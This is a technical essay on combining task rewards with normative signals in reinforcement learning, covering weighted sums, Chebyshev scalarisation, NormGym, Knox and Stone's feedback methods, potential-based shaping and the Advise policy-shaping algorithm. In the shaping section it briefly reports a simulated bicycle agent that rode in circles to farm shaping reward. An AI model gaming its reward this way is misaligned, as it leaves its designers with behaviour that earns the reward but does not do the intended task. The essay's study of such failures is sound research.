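Suppose the clerk has to take a parcel to the back office, and a queue of customers stands in the way. Delivery earns an environmental reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.95. The violent route goes straight through the queue in 4 steps, and at step 2 the clerk knocks a customer down, which has a normative score of −1. The peaceful route goes round the queue in 7 steps, each with a normative score of 0. The clerk can also stay at the counter and help customers indefinitely, with a normative score of 1 for each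 customer helped.

A reward at the first step counts in full, so delivery at step 4 is worth $0.95^3 = 0.857$ and delivery at step 7 is worth $0.95^6 = 0.735$. Helping forever is worth $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = 20$.

| Behaviour | Task return | Normative return | Total with weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent route | 0.857 | −0.95 | $0.857 - 0.95w$ |
| Peaceful route | 0.735 | 0 | $0.735$ |
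| Endless kindness | 0 | 20 | $20w$ |

Most designers would want the peaceful route. It has a higher total than the violent route only if $w$ is above 0.129, and a higher total than endless kindness only if $w$ is below 0.037, so no weight gives it the highest total. The violent route has the highest total when $w$ is below about 0.041, and endless kindness, in which the clerk never delivers the parcel, has the highest total above that. Where the two are equal, both are worth about 0.82 and the peaceful route is worth 0.735. Normalising the rewards doesn't help, because it only changes $w$.

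Tuning the weight by trial and error is frustrating because no value works. At 0.03 the clerk is violent, and at 0.05 it never leaves the counter. A designer who sees both results would probably waste time on a finer search between them.

If the clerk helps $n$ customers before setting off to deliver the parcel, its total is $0.95^n$ times the total for setting off at once plus $1 - 0.95^n$ times the total for helping customers for ever. This is a weighted average of the two totals, so it can't be higher than both. If helping one customer is worth the delay, so is helping the next, and the clerk never delivers the parcel. Adding a closing time helps only a little. With a weight between 0.041 and 0.184, a clerk that knows when the day ends does best to help customers until four steps before closing and then take the violent route. With a higher weight, it doesn't deliver the parcel at all.

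### Why a straight line misses the middle

The failure is easier to see on a graph with task return on the horizontal axis and normative return on the vertical axis. The violent route is the point furthest to the right, slightly below the horizontal axis. The peaceful route is a little to its left, on the horizontal axis. Endless kindness is on the vertical axis, at 20.

For a given weight, all points with the same total lie on a straight line that slopes down from left to right. A small weight makes the line steep and a large one makes it shallow. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it moves up and to the right without changing slope. A straight segment from the violent route to endless kindness has a height of 2.04 directly above the peaceful route, which is at height 0. Whatever the line's slope, at least one end of the segment is therefore still ahead of the line when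 it reaches the peaceful route, so the last point it touches is always one of the two ends.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights, and the Pareto front as the set of Pareto-optimal policies. Every policy on the hull is also on the front, but a policy on the front may not be on the hull. If the clerk has only the three behaviours in the table, the peaceful route is on the front but not on the hull. The survey gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves two kinds of client, but no pair of weights makes it the best choice.

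If both minerals in the mining example have market prices, the weighted sum is revenue, and an owner who picks the mixed site is giving up money. Likewise, if knocking a customer down were only as bad as delivering 0.02 fewer parcels, the violent route would be the right one. The clerk example counts against weighted sums only if the designer's preference for the peaceful route doesn't come from assigning a fixed value to each violation and each kind act. Preferences about most norms probably don't come from such values, since people who object to knocking customers down rarely think that helping somebody else afterwards makes up for it.

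The gap also appears in trained agents. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine finds more valuable treasure the further it travels but loses 1 point per step. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and the middle ones lie below the line between the extremes, as the peaceful route does. They trained Q-learning agents on weighted sums with 11 weightings, for 400,000 steps each, and found only the two extreme solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options for each action instead of a single total, found nine. Hypervolume, a common measure of how well a set of solutions covers the possible trade-offs, was only slightly lower for the two extremes (778) than for all ten solutions (802).

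Pareto Q-learning lets the designer look at the finished policies and pick one. Roijers and colleagues consider this easier than choosing weights in advance, because people find it hard to judge hypothetical trade-offs. However, the method needs so much memory that Shah and Jeewa could not run it in their second environment, which has four rooms and three kinds of object to collect.

Chebyshev scalarisation is another way to combine the objectives into a single number. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The peaceful route falls short by 0.122 on the task and 20 on the norms. With weights of 30 on the task and 1 on the norms, its largest weighted shortfall is 20, compared with 20.95 for the violent route and 25.7 for endless kindness, so the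 method selects the peaceful route.

In practice, the method found only three of the ten solutions in Deep Sea Treasure, and fewer solutions than the weighted sum in the four rooms. This is likely because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, the largest shortfall over a whole episode is not the sum of the shortfalls at each step, and Q-learning depends on rewards that add up. The four rooms result also shows that how much a weighted sum misses depends on the environment. When the good compromises form a front that bulges outwards, each one can be reached with some choice of weights.

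### A coin toss with a better score

The clerk example is a weaker argument against weighted sums if the clerk can randomise. Suppose the clerk tosses a biased coin every morning, takes the violent route with probability 0.857 and otherwise helps customers for ever. The average task return is 0.735, the same as on the peaceful route, but the average normative return is higher, at 2.04. The peaceful route is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal. Roijers and colleagues explain that, in general, for every policy that no weight makes the best, some random mixture of policies from the convex hull does at least as well on average.

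A clerk with a memory doesn't need to flip the coin. If it helps three customers and then takes the violent route, it delivers the parcel at step 7, the same step as the peaceful clerk, and its normative return is again 2.04.

In terms of total returns, then, the weighted sum misses nothing of value. But the clerk with the coin knocks a customer down on about six days out of seven, and the clerk with the memory does so every day. Roijers and colleagues say that randomising can be unethical, for instance when a policy decides how to treat a patient. Part of the problem is that the normative reward lets kind acts cancel out violence. Any method that judges a policy only by its total normative return has the same problem, including those that find the whole Pareto front.

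### Scoring only violations

The simplest repair is to penalise violations without rewarding kindness. Endless kindness is then worth 0, and the violent route scores below the peaceful one for any $w$ above about 0.13. The designer only has to set the weight high enough, which is a serious objection to the premise that the weight is hard or impossible to set. Both designs are common. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, describes work that adds an ethical reward to the other rewards and work that only penalises unethical behaviour.

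A designer who wants to keep a reward for kindness can give it a separate weight. With a weight of 0.2 on violations and 0.03 on kind acts, the violent route is worth 0.667, the peaceful route 0.735 and endless kindness 0.6. Lowering the score for each kind act from 1 to 0.25 also works, but then the weight shared by violations and kind acts must lie between 0.129 and 0.147. In both cases the clerk goes straight to the back office without helping anyone on the way, so the reward for kindness does not affect its behavior.

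Scoring only violations also works only if the classifier makes few mistakes. Suppose it wrongly marks step 4 of the peaceful route as a violation. Both routes then contain one violation, and the violent one is shorter. At weights below about 0.90, the violent route has the highest total. Above that, both totals are negative and the clerk does best to stand still, so no weight favors the peaceful route any longer. Such errors are likely, since the classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant* is less accurate on text from new sources than on the comic itself.

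### Calculating the weight

A designer may be able to calculate a sufficient weight instead of searching for it. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give a method for environments with finitely many states and actions. They also assume that an ethical policy exists, by which they mean one that never breaks a norm and that earns as much reward for praiseworthy acts as any policy can. If there are several, they want the one with the highest task return. The method has three steps:

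1. Compute the convex hull, using a planning algorithm that requires a complete model of the environment.
2. Take the policy on the hull with the highest ethical return and the one with the second highest.
3. Find the weight at which the total of the more ethical policy overtakes that of the other. Any larger weight makes the ethical policy the best one.

Under their assumptions, such a weight always exists. The ethical policy has the highest ethical return, so its weighted advantage over other policies grows in proportion to the weight and eventually exceeds any task reward it loses.

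They demonstrate the method on a game in which litter blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw the litter aside, which may hit a pedestrian, or take it to a bin, which costs time. The hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
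| Take the litter to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two policies have equal totals when $0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w$, which gives $w = 7$. With a weight of 7.1, a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Maximizing a weighted sum can produce the compromise policy in the middle row, but not the peaceful route.

For the clerk, the same method gives a weight of 0.13 if only violations count. If kind acts count as well, an ethical policy must earn as much reward for kindness as possible. The only ethical clerk is then one that never delivers its parcel, and according to the method, any weight above 0.041 will produce this behaviour. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that the agent will maximise the ethical reward as the designer wrote it. The litter game avoids this problem because the agent can put the litter in the bin only once.

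The required weight also depends on where the agent is. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to an agent that has its own destination and can rescue people from drowning. A weight of 0.53 was enough for ethical behaviour if the agent always began at the usual starting point. Ethical behaviour in every state required a weight of 3.56, because in one state the agent has almost reached its destination and has to turn back for a rescue.

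The weight the clerk needs rises in the same way. Once it has taken its first step towards the queue, carrying on is worth $0.9025 - w$, and going back to take the peaceful route is worth 0.698, so the weight must now be above 0.20 instead of 0.13. A clerk that follows its best policy never takes that step, but one that sometimes acts at random will. When only violations count, an exact maximiser does no worse if the weight is set well above the calculated value, but an agent that is still learning may.

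### Agents that learn to wait

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning agents under a penalty that was high enough in theory. NormGym is a set of small grid worlds, such as a café and a post office. A newcomer has to reach a target and then leave, among other agents who share a norm it hasn't been told about. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as a forbidden door or a zigzag queue. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a visible red cross. Task success gives half a point for each of the two goals. Joint success counts only episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

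Most of the paper is about whether language models can work out such norms by watching others. As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of the table of Q-values. They trained a separate agent for a million steps on each of 50 norms. The reward was a weighted sum: 10 for each goal, −0.1 for each step, −5 for a collision and −20 for a violation.

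One violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals and outweighs the 10 in step penalties that an agent could avoid over a 100-step test episode. A shortcut that breaks the norm never increases the total reward if a permitted route leads to the same goals. A scripted planner that knows the norm achieves joint success in every test episode, and an exact maximiser should come close to that.

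To measure the effect of the penalties for violations and collisions, Li and colleagues retrained the agents without them. In another comparison, they kept the penalties and added a dense reward of 6 for every step towards the goal and −6 for every step away from it. They used a plain network (MLP) and one designed to process maps and images (CNN). Each row of the table gives the results of 150 test episodes in the café where the agents had trained.

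| Network | Reward | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No penalties | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | Penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| MLP | Penalties and dense reward | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| CNN | No penalties | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| CNN | Penalties | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| CNN | Penalties and dense reward | 54.7% | 7.3% |

The penalties eliminated most of the agents' task success and barely improved joint success, which rose from 10 episodes to 12 with the plain network. The agents spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in roughly a fifth of the episodes they did nothing else. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents were avoiding penalized violations by not moving, but about 64% of the episodes still included a collision.

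These agents come closest to what Al Nahian and colleagues describe, but the Pareto proof shows that they had not maximised the sum. A newcomer that waits through an entire episode breaks no norm but reaches neither goal, and the planner reaches both without breaking a norm. Even an agent that can't work out the norm has a better option than waiting. Without discounting, waiting for 100 steps loses 10 in step costs, while reaching both goals in 20 steps and breaking the norm once loses only 2 overall. The agents probably incurred many penalties while moving at random, before they had learned how to reach the goals, and this lowered their Q-values for moving below those for waiting.

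The dense reward should help with this problem, since it rewards progress long before the agent reaches a goal. It raised task success from 10.7% to 39.0% with the plain network and from 16.0% to 54.7% with the other network. Joint success hardly changed with the plain network and fell from 19 episodes to 11 with the other. One likely reason is that a reward for getting closer favours the shortest path, and Li and colleagues had designed the test episodes so that the shortest path breaks the norm.

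Some of this failure comes from the network's limited input rather than from adding rewards. For example, one norm forbids moving on four turns in a row, but the input records only the most recent move. The agents had no joint successes on norms about queues or about the timing or direction of movement. Norms about forbidden doors, seats and areas are much simpler because they depend only on where the agent steps, but joint success on them was still only 33% with the plain network and 44% with the other network.

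Li and colleagues tried only two penalties for a violation, 20 and 0, and trained one agent per norm in each condition. A penalty of 5, or one that grows during training, might have worked better. The experiment shows that a weight can be right for an exact maximiser and still ruin a real agent's learning, but not that every weight would fail.

The agents also had to discover each norm by breaking it, with a penalty of 20 each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, achieved joint success in 90.7% of episodes when the researchers told it the norm in words. A normative classifier can likewise score an action from its description before the agent takes it. A weighted sum doesn't use this advance score, because the agent receives the score only after acting, as part of the reward.

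## Changing the reward, the value estimate or the choice of action

A weighted sum adds the normative signal to the task reward. A designer can also add the signal later, to the value estimates or to the scores the agent uses to choose an action. Where the signal is added determines how soon it takes effect and whether the effect lasts.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared these options using human feedback. In their TAMER system, a trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback. The agent fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to this feedback to predict how much the trainer would approve of action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted approval learns quickly, but many agents that learn from the task reward overtake it after enough episodes. Knox and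 Stone wanted to combine TAMER's fast early learning with the better final performance of agents that learn from the task reward.

### One form and one customer

Four of the eight methods they tried worked well. Knox and Stone (2012) retested these four in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, using the names below. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the trainer's influence.

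- Reward shaping adds the predicted approval to the reward: $R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$.
- Q augmentation adds it to the Q-value, both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its estimates: $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$.
- Action biasing uses the same sum, $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$, but only when the agent chooses an action.
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest $\hat H$ with probability $\min(\beta, 1)$, and otherwise lets the agent choose as usual.

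Suppose the post office clerk has one form left and one customer, who will leave unless the clerk helps at once. Stamping the form earns 1 and ends the day. Helping earns 0, and the clerk then stamps the form one step later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the clerk has already learned Q-values of 1 for stamping and 0.9 for helping. The approval model gives helping 0.5 and stamping 0. With $\beta = 0.4$, approval adds 0.2 to helping. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1.

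Reward shaping doesn't change the clerk's behaviour at first, because its stored values still favour stamping. The clerk helps only when it takes a random action. Each time it helps, its estimate for helping moves a tenth of the way towards 1.1. The estimate passes 1 on the seventh occasion, and from then on the clerk prefers to help.

Q augmentation immediately raises the value of helping to 1.1, so the clerk helps on the first day. But the update also uses the raised value. Because the clerk expected 1.1 and helping leads only to 0.9, it lowers the stored value by a tenth of the difference. After seven days of helping, the sum has dropped below 1 and the clerk goes back to stamping. In a table of Q-values, the sum $Q + \beta\hat H$ follows the ordinary learning rule from a different starting point, and the effect of any starting point eventually disappears with experience.

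Action biasing also makes the clerk help on the first day. The update does not include approval, so the stored values stay at 0.9 and 1, and the clerk keeps helping as long as $\beta$ is above 0.2. With control sharing, the clerk helps on 40% of days. The size of the approval makes no difference, because the method depends only on which action has the highest score.

| Method | Preferred action at first | After long training with $\beta$ fixed at 0.4 |
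|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Stamp | Help |
| Q augmentation | Help | Stamp |
| Action biasing | Help | Help |
| Control sharing | Help on 40% of days | Help on 40% of days |

Reward shaping with a fixed $\beta$ is the same as the weighted sum. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, classify Q augmentation as value shaping, and action biasing and control sharing as policy shaping. But *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "policy shaping" for all such methods, including reward shaping.

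### Mountain car and cart pole

In mountain car, the 2010 task, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent loses 1 point at every step, so a faster climb earns a higher total. It learned with SARSA(λ), which is similar to Q-learning but updates each estimate using the value of the action the agent takes next, rather than the value of the best action available. λ sets how far back along the agent's path each update reaches.

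Knox and Stone used approval models from two trainers, one typical of a group of 19 and one the best of the group. They ran each of the eight methods at least 30 times, for 500 episodes per run. With either model, the four methods that later received names earned more total reward than SARSA(λ) alone. Of the other four, one trained the Q-values to imitate $\hat H$ before learning began, which helped only a little. Another gave the agent $\hat H$ as an extra input and did worse than no guidance at all. A third added an extra action, "do what the trainer would approve of most", which helped with the better model and hurt with the typical one. The last turned $\hat H$ into a potential function and had the least influence of all.

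These results depend on the agent's initial Q-values. The four methods did best when the initial values were low. When the values start too high, each time the agent tries an action, its estimate of that action's value falls, so an agent that follows good advice soon rates the advised actions below the ones it hasn't tried. With high initial values, only reward shaping consistently improved final performance.

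In 2012 Knox and Stone used low initial values and added a second task, cart pole, in which a cart must move to keep an attached pole upright. They compared each method with SARSA(λ) alone and with an agent that followed $\hat H$ alone, measuring performance over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing beat these two baselines on both measures in both tasks. Q augmentation also did so in cart pole, but by a smaller margin. Reward shaping helped in mountain car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even at the best weight they tried.

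They also varied $\beta$ widely, because a method that works only at one carefully chosen weight has little practical use. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, both in their results at the worst weight and in the range of weights that helped. Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update of the Q-values. They explain this by arguing that a trainer's approval is useful mainly for exploration. Reward shaping guides exploration only indirectly, by altering the reward, whereas action biasing guides it directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from experience.

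The evidence for such a general rule comes from only four methods in two small tasks. The methods also differed in more than where they applied the feedback, since $\beta$ shrank after every episode for all of them except Q augmentation. Action biasing is also no longer the best method for human feedback, as the later Advise algorithm outperformed it.

In another experiment, the trainer could step in while the agent was already learning from the task reward. The weight rose in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback and fell elsewhere. Action biasing and control sharing both earned more reward than SARSA(λ) alone, but each condition had only three runs.

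### A penalty that the agent gets back

A shaping reward can accidentally change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describes a simulated bicycle that was supposed to learn to ride to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on every lap.

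Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to reward the agent only for changes in potential. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is higher near the goal, the bicycle gains reward as it approaches and loses that reward as it moves away, so riding in circles earns no net reward.

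This kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and the proof is short. Add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

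*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions under which potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The shaping formula must use the same discount as the return, and the potential must be 0 at the end of the episode. The potential can also depend on the whole history, so it can record past misdeeds without changing the best policy.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make an agent give up a violation that increases its return. In the example of the clerk with the parcel, the violent route is worth 0.857 and the peaceful route 0.735 with $\gamma = 0.95$. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −1 from when the clerk knocks a customer down until the parcel arrives, and to 0 at all other times.

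| Step on the violent route | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk to the queue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Knock the customer down | 0 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.902 |
| 3. Walk on | −1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 4. Deliver the parcel | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.857 |

The last column adds up to 0. The clerk receives a penalty for the shove and gets all of it back when it delivers the parcel, plus an amount that makes up for the delay. A potential of −1,000 would give the same total. If the day never ended, the clerk would recover the penalty at 0.05 a step.

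If the designer left the potential at −1 after delivery, the violent route would be worth only 0.043 and the clerk would go around the queue. But this would break the condition on the final state, and the result would be an ordinary penalty whose size somebody has to choose.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a Q-learning agent that receives the extra rewards with one that starts with each Q-value raised by the potential of its state. The paper shows that, given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections to their Q-values throughout and choose actions with the same probabilities. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values. A good guess greatly reduces the exploration needed, and an agent that has not finished learning may behave better because of it, but experience eventually replaces the guess.

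Q augmentation loses its effect for the same reason. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended potentials from states to state-action pairs. Knox and Stone note that Q augmentation is equivalent to a version of this method when there are finitely many states and actions.

The guarantee appeals to researchers who distrust the extra signal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) turns a language model's feedback into a potential so that the model's mistakes cannot change the best policy. It warns that reward functions written by language models without this restriction can, and sometimes do, change the best policy. But correct feedback cannot change it under the guarantee either, so if the best policy for the task is violent, it remains the best even when the language model rightly objects to the violence.

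Other forms of shaping can also preserve the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that converts curiosity rewards into a potential, so that the agent explores more at first but does not end up preferring novelty to the task. Converting a normative reward in the same way would remove the norm from the agent's final behaviour, so a norm needs a reward that can change the best policy. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), even a one-time bonus can change the best policy if it is not potential-based.

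### Guidance and objectives

In Knox and Stone's setting, the task reward alone defined good behaviour. They write that $\hat H$ "provides guidance but not an objective". In 2010 they required the trainer's influence to recede so that the best policies for the task would stay the best. For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, they multiplied the weight by 0.98 after every episode, so it fell to 13% of its initial value after 100 episodes and to almost nothing after 500.

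This makes sense when the trainer's advice and the reward promote the same goal, as in mountain car. Once the agent had learned to drive the car up the hill, further advice could only add the trainer's mistakes.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) takes the same view of advice. It tests an earlier method that was supposed to turn any advice into a potential without changing the best policy, and finds an error in the proof. In a grid of four squares, an agent using this method with bad advice never settled on the shortest route. After the method was corrected, the agent did find that route, but good advice now slowed learning. The paper's alternative, PIES, is a form of action biasing in which the weight on the advice falls steadily to 0. With PIES, the agent found the best route whether the advice was good or bad. PIES worked best when the weight fell to 0 over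 50 episodes for good advice and over 5 for bad advice, so it helps to know the quality of the advice beforehand.

Unlike advice, a normative signal is still needed once the clerk has learned its job, because it is an objective of its own, so its influence must not fade. If the weight in the example with one form and one customer shrank by 2% a day, the clerk would help the customer for 35 days and then stop. This would be a success by Knox and Stone's standard, since the clerk ends with the best policy for the task.

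Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add an ethical term to the reward. They use records of human behaviour to estimate how likely people are to take each action. The agent receives a penalty when it favours an action that people hardly ever take, and a bonus when it neglects one that people nearly always take. Both grow with the distance between the agent's policy and the human one. The added reward is not potential-based, and it is meant to change what the agent ends up doing.

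In one test, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, and five of them are crying. The task reward covers only the milk and the number of steps. With the added reward, the robot learned to run over fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones. It comforted even more than the simulated people whose behaviour it had learned from, because it was trained with SARSA, which takes future bonuses into account. The room has 48,620 equally short routes to the milk, so the robot could often avoid a baby without losing any time. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the robot would behave when violating a norm would increase its task reward.

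### Which conclusions carry over to norms

Knox and Stone ranked the methods by task reward. A designer who cares about norms also has to count violations, which changes the ranking.

Q augmentation is unsuitable here because learning cancels its effect even at a constant weight. Control sharing, one of the two best-performing methods, also becomes a poor choice. At a constant weight of 0.4, the clerk ignores the norm in 60% of its decisions, and at a weight of 1 it ignores the task. The car could reach the top of the hill by following $\hat H$ alone, because the trainer's approval contained knowledge of the task. A normative classifier has no such knowledge, so taking the action it rates highest at each step may never complete the task.

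Reward shaping did badly mainly because it was slow to influence exploration, which matters less when the signal is permanent. With a constant weight, it can produce lasting good behaviour, subject to the difficulties of weighted sums. The remaining objection is that the agent has to commit violations to learn that they are penalised.

Action biasing is the best candidate of the four. It works from the first step, and its effect lasts as long as the weight does. Later work on text games kept the weight constant by using a fixed penalty for immoral acts. But the weight still sets an exchange rate between the normative reward and task return. The clerk helps the customer only if $0.5\beta$ is more than the 0.1 of return lost by helping. Action biasing therefore doesn't satisfy the fourth premise of the case for policy shaping, that re-ranking needs no such rate.

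The wide range of workable weights does not carry over to a normative score either. In the experiment where trainers could intervene, Knox and Stone set the maximum weight for action biasing in mountain car to 100, near the upper end of what had worked. Predicted approval rarely fell outside the range −2 to 2, so it could shift an action's score by 200 points, about twice the total penalty a good policy receives in an episode. This did no harm because the trainer knew how to solve the task and the influence faded. A permanent weight of that size on a normative score would override the task reward whenever the two disagreed, including when the classifier was wrong.

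Their advice to leave the value update alone also needs qualifying. Suppose only violations count, with a score of −1 for knocking a customer down. The parcel clerk has learned by Q-learning, uses action biasing with $\beta = 0.3$, and now stands in front of the queue. Shoving has a Q-value of 0.90, which the bias lowers to a score of 0.60. Waiting for one step has a Q-value of 0.86, because Q-learning assumes that the clerk will take the action with the highest Q-value next, which is to shove. The clerk therefore waits, faces the same choice with the same values at the next step, and never delivers the parcel.

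The Q-values are accurate only if the clerk shoves, which it doesn't. This mismatch persists unless the weight fades over time. SARSA, which Knox and Stone used, can avoid the problem because it learns from the actions the agent takes. With SARSA, the estimated value of waiting falls as the clerk waits, until turning back has a higher value. Approaching the queue then has a value of only 0.66, so the clerk learns to take the peaceful route from the start.

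A trainer's approval and a classifier's score are different kinds of judgement. Knox and Stone assume that trainers consider where an action will lead, so approval resembles a Q-value and adding the two is easy to justify. A normative classifier scores the action described in a sentence, regardless of its consequences. The method in PIES might fix this, because it learns a separate value function that predicts the total future advice after each action. If that function predicted normative scores instead, and its weight did not fade, the clerk could take into account the violations that follow from an innocent first step.

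## How policy shaping combines two judgements of an action

Action biasing adds a trainer's predicted approval to a Q-value, so someone has to decide how much weight to give approval relative to return. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) tried to avoid this decision in *Policy Shaping*. Their algorithm, Advise, treats a trainer's labels as evidence about which action is best rather than as a reward. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the central theoretical contribution of research on human trainers is recognizing that their feedback is not a reward.

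### Labels as evidence

A person watches the agent and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". The person knows the correct label, but some of the labels given are incorrect, and $C$ is the probability that a label is correct.

Suppose one action in one state has received $u$ "right" labels and $v$ "wrong" ones. If the action really is right, the probability of getting these labels is proportional to $C^u(1-C)^v$. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to $C^v(1-C)^u$. Advise starts by treating the two cases as equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the action is right is

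$$\frac{C^u(1-C)^v}{C^u(1-C)^v + C^v(1-C)^u} = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = u - v$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $C^v(1-C)^v$ gives the shorter form. With $C = 0.8$ and a surplus of two "right" labels, the result is $0.64/(0.64+0.04) = 0.94$. Only the surplus matters, so twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones also give 0.94. Each extra "right" label multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 here. If $C$ is 0.55, the factor is only 1.22, and it takes a surplus of 14 labels to reach 0.94. If $C$ is 0.5, the labels carry no information.

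Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the agent's policy and divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the clerk is looking for forms, and its policy gives the front room 50%, the side room 30% and the cellar 20%. The trainer has twice labelled going to the side room "right" and has not commented on the other rooms, which therefore stay at 0.5. The products are 0.25, 0.282 and 0.1, and the new probabilities are 39.5%, 44.7% and 15.8%.

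In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that only one action in each state is right. A "right" label for one action is then evidence against all the others, and the probability that action $a$ is right is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}$$

The same two labels now make the side room 16 times as likely as either alternative before they are combined with the clerk's own policy, and 87% likely afterwards. The assumption makes each label much more informative, but it doesn't suit norms, which usually permit many actions and forbid a few.

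The agent's policy also has to give the probability that each action is best, so Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action and counts how often each action has the highest value. If the designer doubled every reward, the Q-values and the uncertainty about them would both double, and these counts would in principle stay the same. Advise can therefore combine the two sources without putting them in common units.

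### Pac-Man and Frogger

To control the quality of the labels, Griffith and colleagues replaced the human trainer with a program with a list of the best action in every state. This let them vary both $C$ and $L$, the probability that the agent receives a label after an action. The agent played a small version of Pac-Man, with two food pellets and one ghost on a 5 × 5 grid, and a version of Frogger in which a frog crosses a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. It received 500 points for winning, −500 for losing and −1 for each step.

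They compared Advise with three of the methods that Knox and Stone had tested, using the same Bayesian Q-learning agent each time. The table gives the gain in total reward over 300 episodes, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. An agent that learned without labels scores 0.

| Method | Pac-Man, $L=1$, $C=1$ | Frogger, $L=1$, $C=1$ | Pac-Man, $L=0.5$, $C=0.8$ | Frogger, $L=0.5$, $C=0.8$ |
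|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

With perfect labels, Advise did best in both games. With fewer and less reliable labels, it still did best in Frogger, but action biasing and reward shaping did better in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues explain that action biasing gave the labels too much influence, which happened to push Pac-Man towards the goal without causing harm.

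They also tested rare but correct labels ($L = 0.1$, $C = 1$) and constant but almost random ones ($L = 1$, $C = 0.55$). The headings of their results table seem to swap these two conditions. In one of them, control sharing fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man and action biasing to −0.33, while Advise stayed at −0.01. The text attributes this to inconsistent labels, so the condition is probably the one with $C = 0.55$. This would fit Advise's result, because Advise gives each label very little influence when $C$ is close to 0.5.

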